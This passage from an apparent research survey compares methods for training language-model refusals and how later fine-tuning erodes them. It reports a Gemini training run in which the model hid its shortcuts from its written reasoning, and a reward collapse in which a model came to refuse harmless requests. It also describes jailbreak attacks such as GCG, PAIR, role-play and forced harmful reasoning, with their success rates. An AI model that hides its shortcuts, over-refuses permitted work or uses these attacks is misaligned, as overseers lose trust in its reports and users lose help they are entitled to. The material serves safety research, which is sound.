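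The 14-billion-parameter model improved much more from learning the explanations than the verdicts. Its ASR on Fortress was 52.6% before this training, 46.8% after it learned only the verdicts, and 18.8% after it learned only the explanations. This is the best evidence in these studies that learning why an answer is harmful helps with unfamiliar wording. It isn't conclusive, because an explanation also gives the model far more of Claude's text to learn from than a one-line verdict does.

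In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model drafts a summary of its answer, checks the draft against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. This is meant to catch disguised requests, because the draft shows what the answer would contain even when the request hides its aim. For example, a request for a story about a locksmith may look innocent until the draft contains instructions for breaking into a house. However, the hidden reasoning can contain the harmful material, so the method depends on nobody else seeing it.

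### Separating the rules from the computation and the teacher

The content of the rules may be why a model becomes more robust after this kind of training. But the model also writes more text before it answers, and in most open versions of the training it imitates a stronger model. Either change might improve robustness without the rules.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tested training on rules without written reasoning. They gave one copy of a model a safety policy and trained a second copy, which didn't see the policy, to match the first copy's token probabilities. A stronger model wrote the harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 62.3% to 12.4%. A reinforcement learning method that encourages reasoning about safety reached 13.6%, and the results were just as close for two other models. A model can therefore get most of the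 benefit without writing any reasoning.

That still doesn't show that the content of the policy matters. A model trained to imitate sample answers based on the policy had nearly the same ASR, 13.7%, but answered only 81.6% of harmless XSTest requests instead of 88.8%. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to imitate refusals written without the policy. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced their short list of rules with a detailed set of fourteen categories, the ASR changed by less than two points. The exact wording of the rules seems to matter little for resisting attacks, though it may matter more for borderline requests.

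Reasoning can also help without written rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, used GPT-4o to teach models a step-by-step format, then had each model explore different lines of reasoning and rate its own final answers. Each rating combined safety S and helpfulness H, both between −1 and 1:

R = S × H + 2S

An answer with a safety score S of 1 earns between 1 and 3, depending on how helpful it is. If S is −1, a detailed answer to a harmful request scores −3 and a useless one −1. Training then used DPO to favour the better reasoning steps. On StrongREJECT, the Llama version scored 0.88 out of 1 for safety, 0.15 more than the best competing method. Searching through several lines of reasoning before each answer raised the score to 0.94.

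That increase came from extra computation, but the search also used a reward model to pick the best reasoning. Extra computation helps less without such guidance. In the *STAIR* experiments, prompting models to reason improved their safety less than their general performance, and Jin and colleagues found that it made Llama-3-8B worse. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on or off rarely changed whether a model refused.

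The teacher is the hardest factor to rule out, because nearly all the open studies use text from a larger model at some stage. OpenAI's own method is an exception, since the model generates its own training text. The results of Pathmanathan and Huang also count against a simple effect of teacher strength. In the verification study, a model did better when it learned to judge its own answers than when it learned to judge another model's, although the same judge wrote the explanations in both cases. For the Llama model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 13.6% with its own answers and 19.6% with the other model's. Examples that match a model's own mistakes may help more than examples from a better model.

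Cao, Xu and colleagues found that training on 500 such examples gave results comparable to training on all 80,000, and they used no specialised reasoning model to write the examples. The training probably teaches the model to use knowledge about harm that it already has, since 500 examples are too few to teach it much about the content of a long policy.

### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

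A model might settle on a refusal first and then write reasoning to match. If so, the training would have taught it to cite rules, and the citations would be weak evidence of why it refuses. OpenAI's system card for o1 calls it an open research question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking.

Written reasoning has some influence, since reasoning that supported compliance reversed many refusals in Yang and colleagues' tests. But the final answer doesn't always follow from the reasoning. Hu and colleagues gave the two separate weights in Alignment-Weighted DPO because they sometimes disagreed. Correcting the reasoning would have been enough if the answer always followed from it.

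In the verification study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model's reasoning examined the safety of its own response to an attack. After the model learned to judge answers, the rate of these checks rose from 16% to 50%, and the share of all answers that were safe rose from 30% to 79%. Answers that followed a check were almost always safe. But the figures imply that the safe share also rose among answers without a check, from about 17% to 58%. Much of the improvement therefore came without any visible deliberation about the answer's safety.

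Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can also weaken the connection between that reasoning and the model's behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to someone reading only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

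Google's example concerns shortcuts and involves a penalty, whereas deliberative alignment first trains the model to imitate good reasoning, so the effect on refusals could be weaker or absent. The risk seems greatest when a reward depends on the reasoning text without checking its quality. One such reward is CADA's, which gives a full score to any reasoning that precedes a refusal. Jin and colleagues chose it after finding that the reasoning behind correct refusals was generally sound, but a model trained for longer could learn to write a perfunctory explanation.

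If the reasoning does help decide the answer, attackers can target it. One attack in the verification study supplies reasoning that argues for compliance. It succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests to the models trained on STAR-1, and on 90% to 94% of requests to those trained to judge answers. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues add that visible reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how a model makes safety decisions. They propose keeping the benefits of deliberation in the model's weights without having the model write out its reasoning.

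## Refusals trained by scoring the outcome

Nearly all the open models in the previous section learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. Outcome-based training instead scores what the model writes itself. Kim and colleagues trained one small model with each method, and ran the outcome-based version with and without reasoning.

### One small model, four kinds of training

Kim and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and had it imitate about 3,600 samples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful requests. They kept this first stage short so that the model's answers would stay varied enough for reinforcement learning. Training then continued in one of four ways:

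- Imitation: the model copied eight more samples from DeepSeek-R1 for each prompt.
- DPO: the researchers ranked eight responses to each prompt, made four pairs from them, and added an imitation loss on the better response.
- Reinforcement learning with reasoning, which they call TARS: the model wrote eight attempts at each prompt, and a reward scored the final answers.
- Reinforcement learning without reasoning: the reward was the same, but the model wrote only answers, and its first stage left out the reasoning too.

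For harmful requests, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If s is the highest of these ratings, the reward is

r = 1 if s < 0.1, and 1 − s otherwise

An answer rated 0.6 for violence and close to 0 for everything else therefore gets a score of 0.4. For harmless requests, a general preference model scored how well the answer did the task. Responses that didn't mark off their reasoning correctly got a score of 0.

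A model can always become safer by refusing more, so Kim and colleagues ran every method on five mixtures of 2,000 prompts, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. The rest were ordinary instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each method, the results for the five models form a curve that shows how much the method over-refuses at each level of safety.

The tests applied four attacks to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Two of the attacks use the model's weights to search for text that makes it comply, and two reword the request in ordinary language. Averaged over the four attacks, reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering the harmless requests in XSTest. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than imitation with reasoning, so training on scores helped more than reasoning did in this experiment.

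A larger share of harmful prompts in the training mixture made the reinforcement learning models safer and more prone to over-refusal, but hardly changed the models trained by imitation or DPO. Kim and colleagues found that imitation overfitted to its training prompts, and that other training settings didn't fix this. Part of the explanation may be that a model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1 also copies any unsafe answers it gives, however many harmful prompts the mixture contains, whereas reinforcement learning gives such answers a lower reward.

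The comparison covers only one base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the methods would rank in the same order on another model.

### An attack that reversed the order

Imitation with reasoning did better than reinforcement learning without reasoning against GCG, an attack that adds optimised text to the request, but worse against PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request. TARS did best against both attacks.

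For models that reason, Kim and colleagues used GCG to try to make the model write a harmful answer where its reasoning would start. The attack often disrupted the format. The table compares TARS with imitation, both trained on the even mixture. Defence success is the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack | Training | Reasoning properly ended | Defence success in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
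| GCG | TARS | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| GCG | Imitation | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| PAIR | Imitation | 94.8% | 73.0% |

The last column leaves out responses in which the reasoning never ended, which made up nearly a third of TARS's responses under GCG. Defence success on the omitted responses was 83.8% for TARS and 78.9% for imitation. If those two figures come from GCG, as the context suggests, the overall rates were about 90% and 82%. Under PAIR, few responses were omitted, and the gap between the two methods was at least 20 points regardless of how those responses turned out.

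Part of the protection under GCG came from the way the test scored responses. When a response contained the marker that ends the reasoning, the judge read only what came after it. Responses that gave a harmful answer where the reasoning should have been, followed by a safe answer, therefore counted as successful defences. A model without reasoning gives only one answer, so a harmful one counted as a failure. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why imitation with reasoning overtook reinforcement learning without it. The safe answer is a safeguard if the company hides the reasoning from users, but anyone running the model on their own computer can read the harmful one.

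They also expect that an attacker with more computing power, or a better choice of target text, could do more damage. For example, the attacker could force plausible reasoning that leads to a harmful answer, much as Peng and colleagues did.

### Why training on scores might generalise

One likely reason is that on-policy training works on the model's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that, even before reasoning began, the activations for attack prompts and for harmless look-alikes were further apart in the model trained with TARS than in models trained by other methods. They measured this after reducing the activations to two dimensions, which can distort distances, so it is weak evidence of better understanding.

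A second comparison covers larger models. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, used the prompts from STAR-1, the safety reasoning dataset. One version of each model imitated the STAR-1 answers. Another wrote its own answers, and a general preference model scored them. The researchers also tried imitation on two other datasets and preference training on one of those. Both tests run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

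| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None added | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| | Imitation, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| | Preference, R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| | Imitation, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| | Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| | Imitation, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 |
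| | Imitation, R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| | Preference, R2D-R1 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| | Imitation, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| | Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest scores in every column, but the choice of dataset was a better predictor of these models' safety than the training method. Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation on the same prompts was only 0.02 to 0.07, while changing the dataset moved the imitation models' scores by 0.29 to 0.39 on AttaQ. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe than before.

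Results from the third family, IBM's Granite, suggest a reason to prefer on-policy training. Imitating STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 and the Granite model's by only 0.02, though Granite had started higher. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and the DeepSeek model assigned that text a higher probability than Granite did. Jia and colleagues conclude that the success of imitation depends on how well the text matches the model. A model that learns from its own answers avoids this mismatch, and reinforcement learning did improve Granite in most categories of harm.

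They also measured how undecided the models were at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning may change course. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08. On harmful requests, the average was 0.24 for the original DeepSeek model, 0.12 after imitation and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, it was 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00. So reinforcement learning made the model more decided about harmful requests and left it nearly as willing as before to explore several routes through a mathematics problem. This fits its slightly better mathematics scores. It says less about refusals, because the gap between 0.12 and 0.09 is small and a model can be decided about a wrong answer.

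These results don't establish that the refusals were more robust to attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no targeted attacks. They also didn't test for over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind. A reward model scored the AttaQ answers, which could favour a model trained to score well on another reward model.

Testing only plain requests can miss large differences of this kind. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the same DeepSeek model after it was trained to imitate STAR-1. The model responded safely to every direct request, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. The test didn't include a version trained by reinforcement learning.

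### Learning to refuse everything

In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model only on harmful prompts, using the safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, but the model had largely stopped reasoning, its responses were much shorter, and it refused harmless requests along with harmful ones.

The reason is the reward formula. If someone asks how to make a petrol bomb, a flat refusal scores 1, and so would a blank answer or an irrelevant remark. Careful reasoning doesn't raise the score. Training includes no harmless requests, so refusing everything never lowers the model's score.

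Mixing in harmless prompts, with a separate reward for doing the task, prevented the collapse. Responses grew longer as the share of harmless prompts rose. Adding requests that only sound dangerous reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. Scoring the answers to harmful prompts with the general preference model also worked, though it gave developers a narrower range of trade-offs.

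*SAVeR²* (2026), which also trains reasoning models with checkable safety rewards, reports that responses grew slightly longer during training and takes this as evidence of more elaborate safety reasoning. The increase rules out the kind of collapse that Kim and colleagues saw, but longer responses don't necessarily contain better reasoning.

A reward that scores only the final answer can also leave harmful text in the reasoning. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) shows a model that gives a safe refusal even though its reasoning contains harmful expressions. To make the reasoning and the answer agree, the paper adds a reward based on the model's activations.

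### A reward from one label

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, built the penalty for over-refusal into a very simple reward. The researchers need to know only whether each training prompt is harmful. In simplified form, the rewards are

harmful prompt: format + refusal

harmless prompt: format − refusal + helpfulness

The model receives a fixed "format" reward for reasoning about safety before answering, and a fixed "refusal" reward for any answer that matches a stock refusal phrase. It receives a "helpfulness" reward only for answers that are better than the average of its attempts. The training includes no examples of reasoning.

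Trained on the safety part of this reward alone, the base model Qwen2.5-3B became safer than the official chat version, and it over-refused less as training went on. A model can therefore learn to refuse without imitating any refusals, although this model's prompt did include a refusal phrase.

For chat models, the team compared AlphaAlign with training on generic refusals and with imitation of safety reasoning. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates (ASR), with WildGuardTest as a fixed set of disguised requests. The last is the share of harmless requests answered:

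| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | PAIR | GCG | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None added | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| | Generic refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| | Imitated reasoning | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| | AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 27.1% | 44.4% | 11.0% | 96.3% |
| | Generic refusals | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87.3% |
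| | Imitated reasoning | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 89.4% |
| | AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

AlphaAlign clearly outperformed the other two methods on the smaller model. On the larger one, all three methods stopped nearly every attack and differed mainly in over-refusal. On these tests, the training method therefore predicted robustness much better at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

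The measurement may also overstate how often models trained with AlphaAlign refuse. The judge first checked answers for stock refusal phrases and ran Llama Guard 3 only on those without one. AlphaAlign trains a model to produce such phrases, so an answer that contained one and then went on to help could be counted as a refusal.

### A reward from 167 questions

A much more detailed reward comes from Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*. They turned principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, such as whether an answer encourages illegal activity. A language model answers the questions, and the results combine into three scores between −1 and 1:

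R = min(s_harmless, (s_helpful + s_honest + s_harmless) / 3)

If a burglary guide scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness, the average is 0.23. But R is −1, so high scores for helpfulness and honesty can't make up for the harm.

The team trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusal training to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. They compared 100 steps of reinforcement learning with DPO on the same prompts, for either 100 or 800 steps:

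| Training | ASR, six sets of harmful requests | ASR, HarmBench attacks | ASR, AutoDAN only | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 80.3% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 52.6% | 0.7% |

QA-LIGN did better overall than DPO when both were trained for the same number of steps. When DPO was trained for eight times as many steps, it matched QA-LIGN on the harmful requests and beat it on most of the HarmBench attacks, but not on AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts through many generations. Steps are a poor unit of comparison, though, because each QA-LIGN step needs 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 judgements from the language model by the paper's formula, and DPO needs none. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method gives more robustness for the same amount of computing.

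The AutoDAN result may also depend on where the training data came from. HarmBench's attack prompts were developed against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the preferred answers for DPO. Attacks that break one model may be more likely to work on another model trained on its answers.

QA-LIGN trained only on harmful prompts and still refused almost no harmless ones, though the test had just 200 of them. So training only on harmful prompts isn't enough to cause the collapse that Kim and colleagues saw. The collapse also seems to require a reward that gives any harmless text the maximum score, whereas QA-LIGN's reward also counts helpfulness. However, QA-LIGN trained for just 100 steps, so the model had less time to learn a shortcut.

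The reward does contain a different shortcut. When the revision scores higher than the draft, the total is

R_draft + R_revision + 10 × (R_revision − R_draft)

Under the reward formula, a draft and revision that score 0.8 each earn 1.6, while a harmful draft that scores −1 followed by a revision that scores 0.8 earns 17.8. Dineen and colleagues report that harmful drafts persisted after training and expect longer training to improve them, but the formula rewards the model for writing a bad draft first.

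### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

AlphaAlign still rewards a decision to refuse or comply, based on a label for the prompt. With safe-completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, the reward depends on what the answer contains. Yuan and colleagues calculate it as

r = h × s

where s measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Serious violations get an s of 0, and minor ones something in between.

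If someone asks how thieves break into cars, the policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no working instructions. With illustrative scores, detailed instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 earn a reward of 0, a curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2, and an overview with h = 0.7 and s = 1 earns 0.7. The reward multiplies h by s, so neither quality can replace the other, and blanket refusal is a poor strategy here too.

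The imitation stage also changes. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to something safer, rather than only between complying and refusing.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers.

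The safe-completion version gave safe answers more often on dual-use prompts, where the intent was unclear, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. The team measured helpfulness only among safe answers. It rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. The model had replaced curt refusals with explanations and alternatives.

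Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's answers, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for safe completion. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

The unsafe answers that remained were also less severe. This shift still appears when safe answers are counted too, so it isn't just the result of the new model adding many mild failures.

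GPT-5 differed more from o3, giving 9 percentage points more safe answers on dual-use prompts and 10 points more on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much besides their safety training. On 620 prompts about biological risks, GPT-5 was clearly safer than o3, while the two matched versions were equally safe. This suggests that much of GPT-5's lead on those prompts came from something other than safe-completions.

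### Sturdier refusals or fewer of them

Refusal training makes a model's safety depend on how it interprets the request, which is why o3 answered only one of the two equivalent prompts from Yuan and colleagues. A safe-completion model can still avoid a harmful answer after misjudging the request, because its training reward would have penalised o3's answer however the request was worded. This should help against rewording that hides a harmful aim.

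The controlled comparison partly supports this. Its dual-use category includes requests for a historical description of a bomb recipe, much like the past-tense requests that got past GPT-4o. But the safety gain in that category came from both more careful answers and refusals. For clearly malicious requests, where a refusal is the right response, the new training did not improve safety overall. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion version did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one, although Yuan and colleagues believe the extra failures were minor.

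The evidence that safe-completions reduce the need for flat refusals is stronger than the evidence that they make the remaining refusals more robust. The test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, not from attacks designed to break a model, and the study did not test forced openings, later training or edits to activations. GPT-5 also did slightly worse than GPT-4o in Xu and colleagues' past-tense tests, though their strict judge may have counted as failures some of the limited answers that GPT-5 had learned to give.

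This also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, because a model that answers a question about car theft with a safe overview has a lower refusal rate than one that declines, even though it is no more dangerous.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI kept the approach in GPT-5.2, whose safety measures OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes as largely the same as those for GPT-5. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was using the "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult prompts. This is the share of responses and actions that don't violate the safety policies, so a refusal and a harmless partial answer both count as successes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

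Tests with deliberate attacks still measure how often a model refuses. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attacks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had safe-completion training too, and if so, that training can't explain the difference.

The system card gives some evidence that the robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training. In its fixed tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns, in a test where a single unsafe answer in any attempt counts as failure. The comparison with older models on the fixed prompts is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI built those prompts to break the older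 models. The card doesn't explain the new techniques in enough detail to separate the effect of the reward from that of the attacks in the training data.

OpenAI also still uses a refusal boundary, but the boundary depends on the user. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could have a legitimate purpose when the user is flagged as high-risk.

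## What later training does to a refusal

Many models get more training after they have learned to refuse. A company might train one on its customer support conversations, a research group might train one on mathematics, and someone who wants help with crimes might train one on harmful answers. All of this training changes the weights that produce refusals, so it can weaken the refusals even if none of the examples concern safety.

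### Deliberate removal and accidental erosion

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could compromise a model's safety, and that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could weaken it by accident. This summary of the findings comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026).

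Later work has confirmed that refusals are easy to remove deliberately. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals within six gradient steps, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) still describes limited harmful training as a significant threat to aligned models. That paper's defence, SAFEHOLD, reinforces refusals within the fine-tuning loss. Like the loss that protects an answer's first few tokens, it helps only if whoever runs the training uses it.

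Customers of a fine-tuning service can accidentally weaken a model's refusals with harmless data, so screening their data for harmful examples wouldn't prevent this. In *GR-SAP* (2026), every model tested became more harmful as it trained on harmless tasks, including mathematics. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models to refuse by imitation or DPO until almost no harmful request succeeded, then trained them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%. By comparison, a model trained to answer science questions lost only about 10% of its accuracy after similar training.

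Harmless data did comparable damage to refusals whether Guo and colleagues chose the examples that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random set. The damage therefore doesn't seem to come from a few unusual examples, and picking the examples more carefully would not have protected the refusals.

They argue instead that training on harmless data leaves the model's representation of harm largely intact but disrupts the last step, which turns that representation into a refusal. When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the signal for refusal words still rose through the network, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase could halve the attack success rate without changing the weights.

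To find where the training had changed the model, they measured sharpness, which is how strongly a small change to the weights affects the probability of a refusal. For each part of the network they computed

F = (1/N) × Σ g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log probability of the refusal to one request, and took the largest eigenvalue of F. In the last layer, this value rose 11.2-fold after the harmless training, compared with 1.2-fold for the science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the output that small updates easily disturb.

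Part of that rise may only reflect that the model had stopped refusing. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When p falls from 0.98 to 0.05, the squared gradient, which goes into F, becomes more than 2,000 times as large. Sharpness measured after the damage therefore can't establish what caused it. The decoded activations and the effect of the refusal phrase are better evidence that the model could still represent harm.

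Two questions about training methods are easy to confuse: whether a refusal learned by DPO, for example, lasts longer than one learned by imitation, and whether later training by DPO destroys more refusals than later training by imitation.

### Six methods of later training

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared methods of later training. They took chat models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on school mathematics, engineering, legal reasoning or cybersecurity in six ways:

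- Imitation of the sample answers.
- DPO, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones.
- ORPO, which also used pairs of safe and unsafe answers.
- Conditional training, which puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each request and uses the tag again when the model is in use.
- Inoculation prompting, in which half of the training prompts explicitly ask for some undesirable behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and doesn't adopt it generally.
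- Imitation with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

Training ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, or roughly 125 to 4,000 mathematics problems if a problem and its solution take about 200 tokens. The researchers then tried five prompt attacks on each model, including role-play and translation into Zulu.

With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the six methods left the models about equally vulnerable, and results depended more on the model family than on the method. From 200,000 tokens, the methods began to differ. Vulnerability rose fastest with imitation and DPO, and ORPO had the lowest attack success rate (ASR). After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting.

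The averages over all amounts of training are much closer together. These are the attack success rates for the same Llama model:

| Later training | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal reasoning | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Conditional training | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
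| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Imitation with KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The margins of error are 1.0 to 1.9 points, so the methods are practically indistinguishable outside mathematics. Including the smallest amounts of training in the average would partly hide a difference that appears only after more training. But that can't explain why, on mathematics, imitation had the second-lowest attack success rate and the KL penalty had the highest, when Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that imitation is among the riskiest methods and that the KL penalty limits the damage. The graph that most clearly shows a difference between the methods covers only one of the five attacks. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001.

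The data also differed between methods, although the paper describes it as fixed. ORPO and DPO trained the model on unsafe answers marked as worse, which amounts to some extra safety training, while plain imitation used no such examples. ORPO may also have changed the model less. At 800,000 tokens, its accuracy on mathematics was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, so ORPO may have some of its advantage because the model learned less of the new task.

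All these rates are far below the 85.7% that Guo and colleagues reached with 100 examples. The studies used different tests and allowed training to change the model by different amounts. Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early loss of refusals, but that this protection weakened with more training data.

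Results from *Similar Models Learn Differently* suggest that the data used in later training can matter more than the method. The researchers started with small models that had learned to refuse by imitation. DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers rated by an AI model reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points, but DPO on about 20,000 comparisons by users of a chat website reduced them by only 9.1. Reinforcement learning reduced them by 16.9 points when the training task was finding greatest common divisors and by 18.2 when it was solving arithmetic puzzles. Both reinforcement learning results lie between the two DPO results, so the method alone wouldn't have predicted the size of the reduction. The runs also differed in length, and the researchers didn't design them to compare methods.

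### Whether the original method makes refusals last

Nguyen and colleagues used ORPO to teach refusals. How well a method teaches refusals doesn't show whether they survive later training, so that has to be tested separately.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* tested this for DPO. The researchers gave three chat models extra safety training by DPO and compared them with the original models and with models whose activations they steered while running. They then trained all of them on harmless general instructions. The table gives the average ASR before and after that training for two attacks, a role-play prompt and an instruction to avoid refusal phrases:

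| Safety method | Role-play | No refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% |
| Best steering method | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% |

The DPO models had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) both before and after the harmless training, but also the largest average rise, 27.1 points compared with 21.5 for the original models. This rise can overstate how fragile their refusals were, because they blocked nearly every attack at first and so had more refusals that could later fail. Their refusals held up slightly better than the original models' when measured by the share of initially blocked attacks that succeeded after the training. For role-play attacks, that share was 42% for the DPO models and 55% for the original ones. For the other attack, it was 13% and 15%.

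The comparison has no models that learned the same refusals by imitation, so it can't show whether refusals learned through DPO last longer. The original chat models had also learned to refuse before the experiment began, and some control experiments ran only once.

The closest evidence on refusals learned by outcome-based training comes from Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained five models for safety with GRPO, in which a model learns from its own scored answers, and then trained them on school mathematics with many different settings. The further a model moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the more its safety score fell, though larger models lost less. Later training can therefore weaken refusals learned by outcome-based training.

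Sabbaghi and colleagues then changed the goal of the safety training. Ordinary GRPO maximises the model's average reward. Their version, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a certain KL divergence of the current one, because later training could produce any of those models. They show that this amounts to maximising

−λ × log E[exp(−r/λ)]

minus the usual KL penalty, where r is the reward and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. As λ grows very large, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

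Suppose one model always answers the wallet request with a cautious reply that scores 0.8. Another refuses 80% of the time, scoring 1, and gives tips for theft 20% of the time, scoring 0. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the first model gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.59. Later training could easily make the tips more common, because the second model already gives them sometimes.

Models trained with FRPO kept considerably more of their safety than models trained with GRPO, whether the later training used imitation or reinforcement learning. The way a refusal is learned can therefore affect how well it survives later training, at least between these two versions of outcome-based training. The experiment doesn't show how either version compares with learning refusals by imitation.

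A search found no matched test of whether refusals learned by reasoning over rules or by outcome-based training outlast those learned by imitation. Such a test would train copies of one base model to refuse the same requests, each by a different method, bring the copies to similar refusal rates, and then give them all identical later training. Without it, claims that one of these methods produces longer-lasting refusals are guesses.

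### Stock refusals as outliers

There is better evidence on the wording of refusals. Zhang and colleagues argue that stock refusals are easy for models to forget because they are short, hardly depend on the request, and are unlike the model's other text. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with the same five words, while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in only about 1% of answers.

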